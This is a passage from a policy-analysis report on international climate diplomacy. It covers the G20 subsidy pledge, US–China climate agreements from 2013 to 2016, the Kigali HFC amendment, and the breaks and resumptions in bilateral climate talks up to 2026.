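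G20 leaders had restated the subsidy pledge at many of their summits, but IISD points out that they did not do so at Johannesburg in November 2025. Most members did agree on other climate language there, over American opposition.

The United States took over the presidency a week later. The US Department of State's *United States Assumes Presidency of the Group of 20* (2025) names three themes, which are less regulation, affordable and secure energy supplies, and new technology. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, climate change is off the agenda, along with debt, development and inequality. NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda* reports that Washington cut the 16 working groups to four and replaced talk of an "energy transition" with "energy abundance", the title of a ministerial meeting in Houston in September 2026. The administration also refused to invite South Africa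 to any meeting. Martí Noticias' *Estados Unidos excluye a Sudáfrica del G20 y redefine prioridades globales* quotes Secretary of State Marco Rubio criticizing, among other things, the South African presidency's focus on climate change.

A shorter agenda has not made agreement easier so far. The foreign ministers left Atlanta on 31 October 2026 without a joint text, mainly because of the war in Ukraine, according to The Rio Times' *G20 Talks Done, Miami Summit Is Next Test* (2026). Washington did not invite the heads of the IMF and the World Bank to the leaders' summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to *US does not invite IMF, World Bank heads to G20 summit* (2026). Those two institutions produced much of the independent evidence on members' subsidies.

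### Compared with a forum built for climate

The MEF and the G20 have nearly the same members, and in 2009 their leaders met 11 weeks apart. They could not agree at L'Aquila to halve world emissions, but at Pittsburgh they agreed to end subsidies that cost many of them a great deal of money. The number of states can hardly explain the difference, which has more to do with the subject and with finance ministries that wanted the result for their own reasons.

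The economic setting had a drawback, however. Aldy found that 22 of the 30 G20 and APEC countries that had promised to end their subsidies entered emissions targets or actions under the Copenhagen Accord in 2010, and none mentioned subsidies. The finance officials who made the first promise may not have been talking to the environment and foreign ministries that drafted the second. The G20 also did no better than the MEF on the disputes that divided the UN talks. Happaerts and Bruyninckx found that its members brought the same disagreements with them, took few common positions and had no influence on the UN negotiations up to that point. Unger and Thielges are more positive. They think the G20 helped to prepare the language of the Paris Agreement, for example by supporting a deal that included all countries at its Brisbane summit in 2014, and that its main value lies in dialogue.

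The G20 proved more durable than the MEF. Neither has a permanent secretariat, but the G20's presidency rotates, so it kept meeting after 2017, when the MEF fell idle. For several years its declarations included a clause recording that the United States, unlike the other members, did not support the Paris Agreement. Rotation also lets each host set the agenda. Attention to climate dipped when Canada presided in 2010, and the United States removed the subject in 2026. Climate may return to the agenda when Britain takes over in 2027.

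Naím had once named the G20 as the right group for trade, but by 2013 he was citing its meetings as evidence that governments could no longer coordinate, which he blamed on the growing number of conflicting interests involved. Some governments have since tried a smaller and more willing group. The Coalition on Phasing Out Fossil Fuel Incentives Including Subsidies had 17 members in late 2025, according to IISD, and each commits to publish an inventory and a plan. Seven had published or updated inventories, and the Netherlands and Belgium had submitted plans. This is fast compared with the G20, but Canada, France and the United Kingdom are the only G20 countries in the coalition, and none of the five countries that led the consumption table in 2011 has joined.

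## The United States–China climate deals of 2013 to 2016

The smallest group in Falkner's survey has two members, the United States and China. In 2015 they produced 44 percent of the world's fossil CO2. They had led opposite sides in the UN talks for two decades, with China defending Kyoto's exemption for developing countries and the United States rejecting it. Between 2013 and 2016 they nevertheless reached a series of climate agreements.

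| Date | Step | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| April 2013 | Climate Change Working Group | Joint technical projects |
| June 2013 | Understanding on HFCs | Cooperation on phasing down these gases under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer |
| November 2014 | Joint announcement | An American emissions target for 2025 and Chinese targets for 2030 |
| September 2015 | Presidential statement | Common positions for the Paris conference, plus domestic policies |
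| March 2016 | Presidential statement | Both countries to sign the Paris Agreement on 22 April |
| September 2016 | Joint entry into the Paris Agreement | Both countries join, and call for an HFC amendment that year |

### From joint projects to joint targets

The two governments set up the working group during John Kerry's first visit to China as secretary of state, with Stern and Xie in charge. Xinhua's *Joint China-US Statement on Climate Change* (2013) gives the group's task as reviewing existing cooperation and finding new areas for it, in time for a yearly meeting of senior officials called the Strategic and Economic Dialogue. By July the group had five projects, which *U.S.-China Joint Statement on Climate Change* (2014) lists as vehicles, smart grids, carbon capture, emissions data and energy efficiency. None of them limited either country's emissions. But the yearly meeting gave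 officials a deadline to announce something new, which Stern told Georgetown University was quite useful. In February 2014 the governments agreed to use the group to share their plans for limiting emissions after 2020.

By then someone on Stern's staff had suggested that the two presidents announce their Paris targets together in November, when Obama would be in Beijing for a summit. Stern liked the idea but doubted that China, given its ties to other developing countries, would want to be seen so close to the United States.

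Goodell reconstructs the talks in *How a deal was sealed*, mainly from interviews with Stern and John Podesta, Obama's chief adviser on climate. Obama wrote to Xi Jinping in March. In July, Chinese officials said that a deal might be possible, but not before 2015. Obama wrote again in September, and later that month China's vice-premier told him that Xi had decided to go ahead. China did not propose its targets until the last week of October. The Americans wanted China's emissions to peak before 2030, but were told that the Standing Committee, the Communist Party's top leadership body, had already approved 2030 as the date.

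This gave Stern and Podesta a political problem, because critics could say that China had won permission to pollute for another 16 years. They knew that China had an internal goal for non-fossil energy and pressed China to make it public. China agreed the day before the summit and also promised to try to peak its emissions early. In return, it secured language on the different obligations of developed and developing countries. The final bargaining changed what China said in public, but nothing in Goodell's account suggests that either country changed a number because of the other's offer.

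### What the targets added to existing policy

The text published by the Obama administration (2014) says only what each country "intends" to do.

| Target | Policy at the time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| United States: emissions 26 to 28 percent below 2005 in 2025, with best efforts to reach 28 | A 17 percent cut by 2020, and a proposed rule for power stations | About 20 percent below in 2024, followed by a rise in 2025 |
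| China: CO2 emissions peak around 2030, with best efforts to peak early | No public peak date | Up by more than a fifth from 2015 to 2024, with a small fall projected for 2026 |
| China: non-fossil sources supply around 20 percent of primary energy (all energy, not just electricity) by 2030 | 15 percent by 2020, and an unpublished goal of 20 percent by 2030 | Almost 20 percent by 2024 |

The White House's *FACT SHEET* claimed that the American target for 2025 would double the pace of emissions cuts. If emissions in 2005 were 100, the existing 2020 target would lower them to 83, a cut of 1.2 percent a year for 15 years. Reaching the 2025 target of 72 to 74 would then take cuts of 2.3 to 2.8 percent a year for five years. The comparison assumes that the United States would meet the 2020 target, which was not assured. *The China-U.S. Climate Agreement*, an analysis by the World Resources Institute,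 cites the research firm Rhodium Group's finding that meeting that target would require the government to pursue its planned measures aggressively. The 2025 target would require further measures.

The White House nevertheless maintained that the 2025 target was achievable under existing law. C2ES president Bob Perciasepe was more cautious, describing the target as "pushing the limits" of what existing law allowed (*Bob Perciasepe's statement on US-China climate announcement*, 2014).

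China's targets were closer to what it already planned. The White House expected emissions to peak before 2030 because of China's economic reforms, its plans to reduce air pollution and Xi's energy policy. Non-fossil sources supplied about 11 percent of China's energy in 2014, so the existing 2020 goal required a gain of four percentage points in six years. The new goal required a slower pace, with five more points over the following ten years.

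Meeting these targets would still take substantial work. China's energy use was growing, and the White House calculated that the country would need 800 to 1,000 gigawatts of new zero-emission capacity by 2030, more than the capacity of all its coal plants at the time. Some American critics argued that China had promised to do nothing until 2030. Goodell quotes Senator Sheldon Whitehouse's reply that China could not wait until 2029 to build 1,000 gigawatts.

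A better criticism is that China pledged when its emissions would peak but not at what level. WRI noted that in scenarios with a peak around 2030, emissions reached about 10 billion tonnes of CO2 a year. China emitted about 13 billion tonnes in 2024, according to EDGAR. Inventories probably don't differ by that much, so China could keep its promise with emissions about 30 percent higher than analysts had assumed.

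The United States missed its target by at least six percentage points, judging by Rhodium's estimate for 2024 and the rise in emissions that followed. China reached its energy goal, or came very close, six years early. It may well meet its peak goal too, although one projected fall does not establish a peak. Kelly Sims Gallagher, an energy policy scholar who had advised the Obama administration on China, told the National Committee on US–China Relations (NCUSCR) during Trump's first term that China had "faithfully implemented" its promises. But one of her examples, China's emissions trading system, fell short of what the two presidents had announced. They had said it would start in 2017 and cover several industries, including steel, chemicals and paper. China formally launched it that year for power stations alone, and trading began only in 2021.

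### Would they have set these targets anyway?

Podesta recalled that the Standing Committee had already cleared the 2030 date. That recollection and the internal energy goal both suggest that China set its targets domestically. These parts of the negotiators' accounts deserve particular weight because negotiators on both sides had reason to credit their own diplomacy.

China had domestic reasons to adopt such targets. Goodell cites an estimate that air pollution contributed to 1.2 million premature deaths in China in 2010. Max Baucus, the American ambassador, told him that the government would face a "social revolt" if it did not act. The government also wanted to rely less on heavy industry and was supporting manufacturers of solar panels, wind turbines and electric cars. It also had reason to choose a target soon, because every government was expected to submit a pledge in 2015 for the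 Paris conference.

In the United States too, domestic policy came first. Obama had ordered new rules for power stations in 2013, and the Environmental Protection Agency proposed them in June 2014, five months before the announcement. Congress would not pass a climate law, so American officials based their pledge on the powers the president already had.

Still, air quality cannot explain all of China's promises. Filters remove soot and sulphur from a chimney but leave the CO2, and a government can clean the air in its large cities by moving coal plants inland. China could therefore have reduced smog without a national peak in CO2 emissions, let alone a public promise of one. Chinese officials who wanted reform may also have found an international promise useful at home, as finance ministries did with the G20's subsidy pledge. *Anticipating COP 21, The US-China announcement on climate change*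 (2015) cites a Chinese magazine interview with Xie, published under a headline that presents the climate targets as a way to promote reforms.

The talks most plausibly changed the timing and form of the targets. China announced its peak date alongside the United States, months before it had to, and published a goal it had previously kept private. It is much harder to show that either country would otherwise have chosen weaker targets, because that would require internal records of the options each government considered, especially the Chinese leadership's deliberations before October 2014.

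The deal also did little to win over American opponents of climate policy, who had long argued that cuts were pointless while China did nothing. Mitch McConnell, the incoming Senate majority leader, immediately called it an "unrealistic plan," according to the Chicago Sun-Times' *U.S., China unveil climate change pact* (2014).

### What carried over into Paris

The clearest evidence of the deals' influence is in the wording of the Paris Agreement. The 1992 climate treaty put countries into two fixed lists and recognised their "common but differentiated responsibilities". In the 2014 announcement, the two presidents kept this principle but added "in light of different national circumstances", and the Paris Agreement contains almost the same phrase. Stern (2018), in *The Paris Agreement and Its Future*, argues that the added phrase ties a country's treatment to its material circumstances, which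 change over time, rather than to its place on a 1992 list. China could equally point out that the old principle was still there. CSIS's *Key Takeaways from Today’s U.S.-China Climate Announcement* credits text from the announcement with bridging the divide between developed and developing countries at the UN conference in Lima a month later.

A second phrase in the Paris Agreement came from the presidential statement of September 2015, reproduced in the USC U.S.-China Institute's *U.S.-China Joint Presidential Statement on Climate Change* (2015). Developed countries wanted common rules for reporting emissions, but many developing countries feared they could not meet them. The presidents proposed flexibility for "those developing countries that need it in light of their capacities", and the Paris text differs by one word. The wording made flexibility depend on need, so in principle a country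 as capable as China could not claim it merely because it was a developing country. The statement also called for mid-century strategies for cutting emissions, as the Paris Agreement later did.

The United States and China were well placed to write such compromises because each led one of the camps. Wording that both accepted was likely to be acceptable to many other countries.

Other parts of the agreement came from outside the United States–China deals. Stern traces the agreement's combination of national pledges and common rules to a 2009 Australian paper. The 1.5°C goal did not come from the two presidents, who mentioned only the 2°C limit in their statements.

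The presidents also hoped to encourage other countries to announce targets. In the Obama administration's *Joint Statement by President Obama and President Xi Jinping of China* (2016), they noted that some 186 countries had put forward climate plans by the time the Paris conference opened. But the UN conference of 2013 had already invited every party to submit one, and the EU had agreed on its 2030 target in October 2014, before the joint announcement. India submitted a pledge but, unlike China, did not name a peak year for its emissions. The announcement may have improved some pledges by removing an excuse for waiting and making a deal in Paris look much likelier, but the number of pledges alone does not show that it did.

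The pair's size mattered more directly once the Paris Agreement was complete. To enter into force, the agreement needed at least 55 countries with at least 55 percent of global emissions (Volcovici, *U.S., China to sign climate accord this month*). China and the United States accounted for about 38 percent on the list the UN used to apply this rule. When they joined together on 3 September 2016, they supplied more than two thirds of the required emissions but only two of the 55 countries. The agreement took effect on 4 November, which Stern estimates was two or three times faster than any expert could have predicted. He attributes the speed to the Obama administration's diplomacy, and the two countries' large share of the required emissions supports him on this point.

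### Easy to agree, cheap to abandon

The 2014 announcement contained no penalties, and neither country made its target conditional on the other's. Obama could therefore agree to it without seeking the two-thirds Senate majority that a treaty needs, and Xi could agree without accepting the legally binding limits that China had always refused. They also didn't have to settle whether a US target for all greenhouse gases by 2025 was a fair exchange for a Chinese peak in CO2 alone by 2030.

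These terms leave much to later governments, which is why the Carnegie Endowment (2014) called the goals "squishy". The political scientist David Victor told Goodell it was not yet clear whether this was "an Obama climate agreement or a US climate agreement".

The first setback came in February 2016, while Obama was still in office, when the Supreme Court suspended the power-station rule. Davenport (2016) described the rule as the administration's main way to meet its target. It never took effect, but power stations still reached its 2030 goal (emissions 32 percent below 2005 levels) by about 2019, largely because cheap gas and renewable energy replaced coal. This is further evidence that domestic economic conditions could matter more than the bilateral promise, but progress in one sector was not enough to meet the economy-wide target.

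When Trump abandoned the US target in 2017, China had no remedy under the deal. It could have dropped its own targets in response, but it would have lost much of the benefit to its air quality and manufacturers. These domestic aims make it doubtful that the deal had much influence on China's targets, but they also help explain why China kept to them after the United States left. Two states that had each accepted a burden in exchange for the other doing the same would have had more to lose from a withdrawal.

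Stern defends non-binding targets by arguing that too many countries, including the United States, would have balked at binding ones, and that others would have promised less for fear of falling short. He expected concern for reputation to push governments to do more. That concern did not keep the next American president to the US target, but a binding treaty would probably have failed in the Senate.

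### From the HFC understanding to Kigali

The use of HFCs, which replaced refrigerants that damage the ozone layer, was growing fast. The White House's *United States and China Agree to Work Together on Phase Down* (2013) estimated that a global phase-down could avoid emissions equivalent to 90 billion tonnes of CO2 by 2050, or about two years of the world's total emissions at the time.

The United States, Canada and Mexico had proposed an amendment to the Montreal Protocol four years in a row without success, and China was among the countries that had resisted. Stern began negotiating a short text with Xie in Beijing and finished it by phone before Obama and Xi met at Sunnylands, California, in June 2013. The two presidents agreed to phase down HFCs through the protocol but leave emissions reporting with the UNFCCC. In September, according to the White House's *United States and China Reach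 Agreement on Phase Down of HFCs*, they also backed a formal negotiating group to discuss an amendment, costs, safety and financial help.

Durwood Zaelke, the president of IGSD, a group that campaigned for the phase-down, said at the time that the understanding made it "all but inevitable". Agreement still took more than three years. The two presidents had removed one large obstacle, but the protocol works by consensus, and India and several Gulf states continued to object. The protocol's parties did not set up the formal group until late 2015.

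In the White House's *U.S.-China Climate Change Cooperation Outcomes* (2016), they called for an early freeze on HFC use and more money for developing countries. The parties adopted the amendment in Kigali, Rwanda, that October, with three main timetables:

- Most developed countries began cutting in 2019 and must reach 85 percent below their baseline by 2036.
- China and most other developing countries had to freeze their use in 2024 and must cut it by 80 percent by 2045.
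- India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and the Gulf states have until 2028 to freeze and until 2047 to cut by 85 percent.

Negotiators accepted the third timetable to reach consensus. Dialogue Earth attributes the result to intense talks among the United States, China, India and the EU, in the MEF and elsewhere, so the United States and China cannot take sole credit. But their part in it is better documented than their effect on each other's emissions targets, because China visibly changed its position on using the protocol in 2013.

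The Kigali Amendment's cuts to HFCs are legally binding, and the amendment has survived changes of government better than the 2014 targets. Trump signed a law in December 2020 that required the United States to phase down HFCs, and the Senate approved the amendment in 2022 by 69 votes to 27. American chemical companies had lobbied for the amendment because they made the substitutes. Countries that stay out also face a ban on trading HFCs with the amendment's parties from 2033, a club benefit that the emissions targets lacked. However, replacing a family of industrial gases is much easier than replacing coal and oil.

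## United States–China climate cooperation since 2017

Nine months after the United States and China joined the Paris Agreement together, Trump announced that his country would leave it. Since then the two governments have broken off climate cooperation three times and resumed it twice.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1 June 2017 | Trump announces that the United States will leave the Paris Agreement |
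| 4 November 2020 | The first exit takes effect |
| 19 February 2021 | The United States rejoins under Joe Biden |
| 17 April 2021 | Joint statement after talks in Shanghai |
| 10 November 2021 | Joint declaration at the Glasgow COP |
| 5 August 2022 | China suspends climate talks after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan |
| 14 November 2022 | Biden and Xi agree in Bali to resume them |
| 14 November 2023 | Sunnylands statement |
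| May and September 2024 | A joint working group meets in Washington and Beijing |
| 27 January 2025 | The United States gives notice of its second exit from Paris, which takes effect a year later |
| 27 February 2026 | The United States gives notice that it will leave the UNFCCC in a year |

The first break came from a change of government in the United States, without a preceding crisis over another subject. Trade in clean technology had already been contentious under Obama, whose administration put duties on Chinese solar panels in 2012 and still negotiated the 2014 joint climate announcement with China. Trump complained that the Paris Agreement favoured China at American expense, but he did not impose his own solar tariffs until seven months after he announced the withdrawal.

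The US exit from the Paris Agreement was slow because a country cannot give notice in its first three years as a party, and the exit takes effect a year after notice. According to a UN briefing reported by 21st Century Chronicle, the United States left on 4 November 2020, the day after the presidential election that Trump lost, and rejoined on 19 February 2021. It was legally outside the agreement for only 107 days, but its climate talks with China had been idle for almost four years.

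### Kerry's separate track

A week after Biden's inauguration, a reporter at a White House (2021) briefing asked John Kerry, the new climate envoy, how he would get China to negotiate when relations were so poor. Kerry called climate a "critical standalone issue" and said the two governments had to "compartmentalize". He said the United States' other serious disputes with China, over intellectual property, market access and the South China Sea, would "never be traded" for anything to do with climate.

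Kerry's promise was partly aimed at Americans. Before Biden took office, a commentary from the think tank Brookings had warned that Kerry might fly straight to Beijing and plead for climate to be central to the relationship. Kerry reassured people who shared that worry, but he also told China that it would get nothing on other issues in return for cooperating on climate.

China rejected the idea the next day. Zhao Lijian, a foreign ministry spokesman, said cooperation in particular areas was "unlike flowers that can bloom in a greenhouse despite winter chill", according to The China Project's *Beijing rejects idea of climate as ‘standalone issue’ in U.S.-China relations* (2021). He added that nobody should expect China's support in global affairs while interfering in its domestic affairs.

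The foreign minister, Wang Yi, repeated the point in September 2021, when Kerry was in Tianjin for talks. According to the ministry's account, *Wang Yi Meets with U.S. Special Presidential Envoy for Climate John Kerry* (2021), Wang said that Washington wanted climate to be an "oasis" in the relationship, but that an oasis surrounded by deserts would sooner or later turn to desert too. He wanted the United States to stop treating China as a threat and to act on two lists of grievances that China had presented that summer. Kerry replied that climate was "not a geostrategic weapon", Stanway reported for Reuters in *U.S. climate envoy Kerry urges China to keep politics out* (2021).

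CNN's *The US and China can't get along* (2021) notes that Kerry had not met Wang on his previous visit, in April. That visit produced a joint statement, but the Tianjin talks did not. Li Shuo, then at Greenpeace, told CNN that Chinese officials also doubted American promises, because Obama's climate legislation had never passed and Trump had left the Paris Agreement. The first break in cooperation was therefore still affecting the talks after the United States had rejoined the agreement.

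Even so, the two governments reached an agreement ten weeks later. In the *U.S.-China Joint Glasgow Declaration on Enhancing Climate Action in the 2020s* (2021), they said they intended to set up a working group and to submit their 2035 climate pledges in 2025. China said it intended to produce a national methane plan before the next COP, and that it would reduce its coal consumption between 2026 and 2030. The declaration set no new emissions target for either country. Wang and Woodroofe (2021, *ASPI Note*) credit it with giving the Glasgow negotiations new momentum in their last days.

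### Taiwan and the suspension of August 2022

In early August 2022, US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. In *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022), China's foreign ministry cancelled three sets of military talks and suspended cooperation on migrants, legal assistance, cross-border crime, drugs and climate change. The cause of this break is unusually clear because neither country had changed its government or its climate policy, and the ministry named Pelosi's visit as the reason.

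None of the eight measures concerned trade. The Diplomat (2022) observed that China had picked the Biden administration's top priorities. A country can protest with little harm to itself by suspending talks that the other side values more. China's emissions depend on its own energy policy, which it could continue without meeting American envoys, whereas a trade embargo would have hurt its exporters. Kerry had spent 18 months explaining how urgent climate cooperation was, which made suspending it a more useful way for Beijing to apply pressure.

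Washington had little to offer China in exchange for keeping the climate talks separate from other disputes. Shi argued in *Climate crisis*, a South China Morning Post column, that Beijing saw climate as one part of a grand bargain, and that Biden's refusal to trade concessions left Kerry in an almost impossible position. But concessions on Taiwan or technology would have proved Biden's domestic critics right. The talks could stay separate only if both governments kept them that way, and Beijing had said from the first week that it would not.

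However, the separate track did not fail completely. The two governments agreed on the Glasgow declaration when relations were already bad, and talks resumed after about 100 days even though the dispute over Taiwan remained unresolved. The record supports a weaker claim than Wang's: climate talks could take place in a hostile relationship, but a crisis over another issue could stop them at any time.

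### Sunnylands and the working group

Biden and Xi agreed to resume the talks when they met at the G20 summit in Bali on 14 November 2022. Kerry did not travel to Beijing for full negotiations until July 2023. Wang again told him that climate cooperation advanced "under the overall climate of China and the United States" (Hong Kong Free Press, 2023).

That November, Kerry and Xie Zhenhua spent four days at Sunnylands, the California estate where Obama and Xi had reached the HFC understanding ten years earlier. In the resulting *Sunnylands Statement on Enhancing Cooperation to Address the Climate Crisis* (2023), the two governments decided to start the working group they had announced at Glasgow. They backed the G20's goal of tripling the world's renewable energy capacity, and each aimed to advance at least five large carbon capture projects by 2030. They also promised that their 2035 pledges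 would cover the whole economy and all greenhouse gases. CSIS's *What the Sunnylands Statement Means for U.S.-China Climate Cooperation* describes this last promise as new for China and one the United States had been seeking.

The statement came out a day before Biden and Xi met near San Francisco, which CSIS took as a sign that both leaders supported it. The Glasgow declaration had come five days before the two leaders' video summit. The timing of both fits Beijing's view that climate cooperation depends on the wider relationship. However, it doesn't prove that view, because the annual COP is also held at least partly in November, and the two governments have often made climate deals just before or during it.

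John Podesta and Liu Zhenmin, who had succeeded Kerry and Xie, led the working group's first meeting in Washington on 8 and 9 May 2024, two and a half years after the two governments said they would set up the group. The second meeting, in Beijing that September, covered subjects including the two countries' pledges for 2030 and 2035, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold meeting on enhancing climate action* (2024). Schonhardt (2024) reported in *US-China climate talks end without major commitments* that the talks narrowed differences over climate finance but produced no major commitments, and that further cooperation could depend on the American election in November.

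The participants held a round table for local governments alongside the September meeting. China Policy's *PRC holds climate meeting with US at both national and sub-national level* interprets the round table as a possible safeguard against a Trump presidency.

### The second exit and the summits of 2026

Trump ordered a second withdrawal from the Paris Agreement on his first day back in office. The United States had been a party again for almost four years, so the initial three-year bar on withdrawal no longer applied. The UN's formal notice, *United States of America* (2025), gives 27 January 2026 as the effective date. Newsmax's *US Formally Leaves Paris Climate Agreement* (2026) reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio also closed the State Department's climate office and dismissed staff who worked on the global negotiations. Chinese officials therefore lost their usual counterparts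 as well as a treaty partner.

The administration then went further than in Trump's first term by notifying the UN that it was leaving the UNFCCC. E&E News' *Clock starts ticking for US withdrawal from climate treaty* (2026) calls the exit unprecedented and gives its effective date as 27 February 2027. As of November 2026, the United States was outside the Paris Agreement but still formally a party to the UNFCCC. ABC News' *What to know about COP31* (2026) reports that the United States sent no official delegation to COP31 in Turkey that month or to the previous COP.

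American governors, members of Congress and former officials did attend, encouraged by the Democrats' victories in that month's congressional elections. They promised that the country would return to the Paris Agreement "with humility" (Volcovici 2026, *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31*). But they cannot negotiate for the federal government, and a return is harder this time. Only parties to the UNFCCC can join the agreement, so after February 2027 a president would have to rejoin the convention first, and lawyers disagree over whether that would need a new Senate vote.

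Relations between the two presidents have meanwhile improved. Trump and Xi met in Busan in October 2025 and three times in 2026. The published accounts of the 2026 summits list many subjects, but climate does not appear among the reported outcomes:

- At the September summit in Washington they agreed on lower tariffs for some goods, further work on military crisis communications and a dialogue on AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that China would also import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in both 2027 and 2028.
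- Trump used the same summit to urge Xi to produce more refined petroleum, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).
- In November they met in China. The Chinese summary covered trade, drug smuggling, online fraud, the deportation of migrants, AI and Taiwan, as reported in RMF24's *USA otrzymały wyraźne ostrzeżenie od Chin. Trump odpowiedział ws. Tajwanu* (2026). The White House had not yet published its own.
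- After three-way talks with Vladimir Putin that month, the leaders announced agreements on energy and nuclear risks, according to Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026).

The coal purchase matters little for emissions. Burning 10 million tonnes releases roughly 25 million tonnes of CO2, about 0.2 percent of China's annual emissions, and much of the purchase would presumably replace coal from other suppliers. But it shows a change in these summits, which now treat energy as a matter of supply.

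Officials may have discussed climate privately without reporting it. Still, three other subjects that China suspended in 2022 (military contacts, drugs and migrants) were back on the agenda in 2026. In 2022, both governments wanted to cooperate on climate, but a dispute over another issue stopped them. In 2026, relations were better, but one government no longer wanted climate cooperation. Cooperation seems to have required both willing governments and a tolerable relationship between them.

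### What trade rivalry did to the talks

Solar panels, batteries and electric cars connect climate policy with economic rivalry most directly. At the January 2021 briefing where Kerry called for keeping climate separate from other disputes with China, Biden's domestic climate adviser, Gina McCarthy, said that clean energy "has to be manufactured in the United States of America". China dominates solar panel manufacturing, so the closer the administration came to that goal, the more sales Chinese companies would lose.

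Human rights made it harder to keep climate separate from other disputes. Xinjiang was a major source of the silicon in solar panels, and the United States accused China of forcing members of the Uyghur minority to work there. China denied the accusation. Jonathan Pershing, Kerry's senior adviser, told Congress in July 2021 that the climate talks had so far avoided the subject and that "we can separate out" the two issues, according to CNN. But US customs had already begun in June 2021 to block imports containing silicon from one large Xinjiang producer, and a much broader import ban followed in June 2022.

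The dialogue continued through 2024, the year when trade rivalry was most likely to end it. Five days after the working group's first meeting, Biden announced that he would raise tariffs on Chinese electric cars to 100 percent and on solar cells to 50 percent. The group still met again in September, and the administration confirmed the tariffs a week later.

| Break | Change of government | Shock on another issue | Clean-technology trade |
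|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | The main cause | None | Existing duties had not prevented earlier deals; new solar tariffs came later |
| 2022 | None | The main cause: Pelosi's visit to Taiwan | Import bans added to tension, but China did not cite them |
| 2025 | The main cause | None needed | A severe tariff war, but trade talks later resumed and climate talks did not |

Trade rivalry therefore doesn't explain any of the three breaks well. It probably did more to limit what the talks could achieve. For example, opening markets to make solar power cheaper would have conflicted with both countries' industrial policies, and neither the Glasgow nor the Sunnylands text includes an agreement to do so. The two governments did agree on methane, carbon capture and deforestation, where their companies competed less.

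### What continued without the talks

China made most of its most important climate decisions while the dialogue was closed, which suggests that the dialogue was not driving its policy. Xi promised carbon neutrality before 2060 in September 2020, six weeks before the first US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement took effect. That December he set a target of 1,200 gigawatts of wind and solar capacity by 2030. In September 2025, with the second withdrawal under way, he announced the country's first target for an absolute cut in emissions.

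Xi's announcements may still have been aimed partly at the United States. In 2020 he could have been preparing for a Biden presidency. In 2025 he spoke a day after Trump attacked renewable energy at the UN, and CSIS's *Assessing China's New Climate Commitments* (2025) describes his announcement as an apparent response to that speech. China can evidently gain from appearing more responsible than the United States, which gives it a diplomatic reason to make pledges when the United States is absent. But this is a different mechanism from two governments persuading each other to do more.

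American policy also changed independently of the talks. The Inflation Reduction Act, the largest climate law in US history, passed the Senate two days after China suspended the dialogue in August 2022. Congress repealed much of it in July 2025, after Republicans won control of both houses.

China has kept deploying clean energy whether or not the two governments were talking. Its wind and solar capacity reached 1,680 gigawatts in July 2025, well above its 2030 target (Caixin Global, 2025). In the first nine months of that year, it added 240 gigawatts of solar capacity and 61 gigawatts of wind, according to Srivastava's *COP30* (2025). The motives are largely economic. Renewables, batteries and electric vehicles together account for a quarter of China's economic growth, according to the World Resources Institute's *STATEMENT* on the country's latest target.

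China's emissions have been flat or falling since March 2024, two months before the working group first met, according to analyses by the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air (CREA), a think tank. They fell by 3.1 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest drop since the pandemic. Arab News' *China sees fastest emissions drop since COVID-19 due to Mideast war* (2026) attributes the drop partly to a war that disrupted oil shipments through the Strait of Hormuz, and CREA's lead analyst, Lauri Myllyvirta, expects oil use to rebound if prices fall. But coal-fired power generation also fell by 3.3 percent, and dpa-AFX's *Chinas CO2-Ausstoß laut Analyse deutlich gesunken* reports that in the first half of the year coal supplied less than half of China's electricity for the first time.

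The same analysis puts the fall over the first nine months at 0.5 percent. If each of the three quarters contributed about equally to total emissions, emissions must have risen by almost 1 percent in the first half of 2026. The year's decline so far therefore depends on one quarter with an unusual oil shock, and a slump in construction has also reduced steel and cement output. These causes have little to do with diplomacy, so a flat trend is weak evidence for or against the dialogue, as a rise would have been.

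### The 2035 target

China submitted its pledge for 2035 to the UNFCCC on 3 November 2025. It pledged to cut net greenhouse gas emissions by 7 to 10 percent from their peak, "while striving to do better", according to Climate Cooperation China's *China’s new climate commitments*. Dialogue Earth's *China sets ‘conservative’ new climate targets* also lists targets of more than 30 percent of energy from non-fossil sources and 3,600 gigawatts of wind and solar capacity.

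Li Shuo, who had since moved to the Asia Society, told Carbon Brief that the pledge was a "big psychological jump", because earlier targets had only limited the growth of emissions. But the pledge requires little that is not already happening. Reaching 3,600 gigawatts from the July 2025 level takes about 185 gigawatts a year, and China added 301 gigawatts in nine months of 2025. The emissions target also lacks a fixed baseline. A 10 percent cut from a peak of 100 leaves 90, but if emissions first rise to 105, the same cut leaves 94.5.

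Cutting China's emissions from 100 units in 2025 to 90 in 2035 means a reduction of one unit a year. Reaching zero by 2060 would then require cuts of 3.6 units a year, consistent with the World Resources Institute's estimate that emissions would have to fall at least three times as fast after 2035. The institute also expects China to beat its target if current trends continue, as it has with renewables. China's record on other targets is less consistent, and Srivastava reports that it was on course to miss its goal for reducing emissions per unit of GDP between 2020 and 2025.

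China's pledge for 2035 shows some influence from the talks. China submitted it in 2025, as the two governments had planned at Glasgow, and covered all greenhouse gases and the whole economy, as they had promised at Sunnylands. China did this even though the United States was leaving the Paris Agreement and had abandoned its own 2035 pledge, which Biden had submitted in December 2024. China made the Sunnylands promise before the Dubai COP opened, but that conference then encouraged every country to set a target of this kind, so the bilateral promise may not have been decisive.

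The evidence on methane is similar. In November 2023, a year late, China published the methane plan it had promised at Glasgow. Li's *Analysis on U.S.-China Sunnylands Statement* counts the plan's release among the contacts that led to the statement. The talks thus probably affected when China published the plan and which gases its 2035 pledge covered, but they had much less visible effect on the size of its cuts. In the Sunnylands statement, the two countries also promised that their 2035 pledges would be in line with the Paris temperature goal. CREA estimates that this would have required China to cut emissions by 30 percent.

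## The Major Economies Forum after its 2021 revival

Joe Biden reconvened the MEF during a climate summit in April 2021, three months after taking office and more than four years after the group's last known meeting. Dialogue Earth reports that he had invited 40 countries to the summit to announce new pledges. According to the White House, the MEF had not met at leaders' level for more than a decade.

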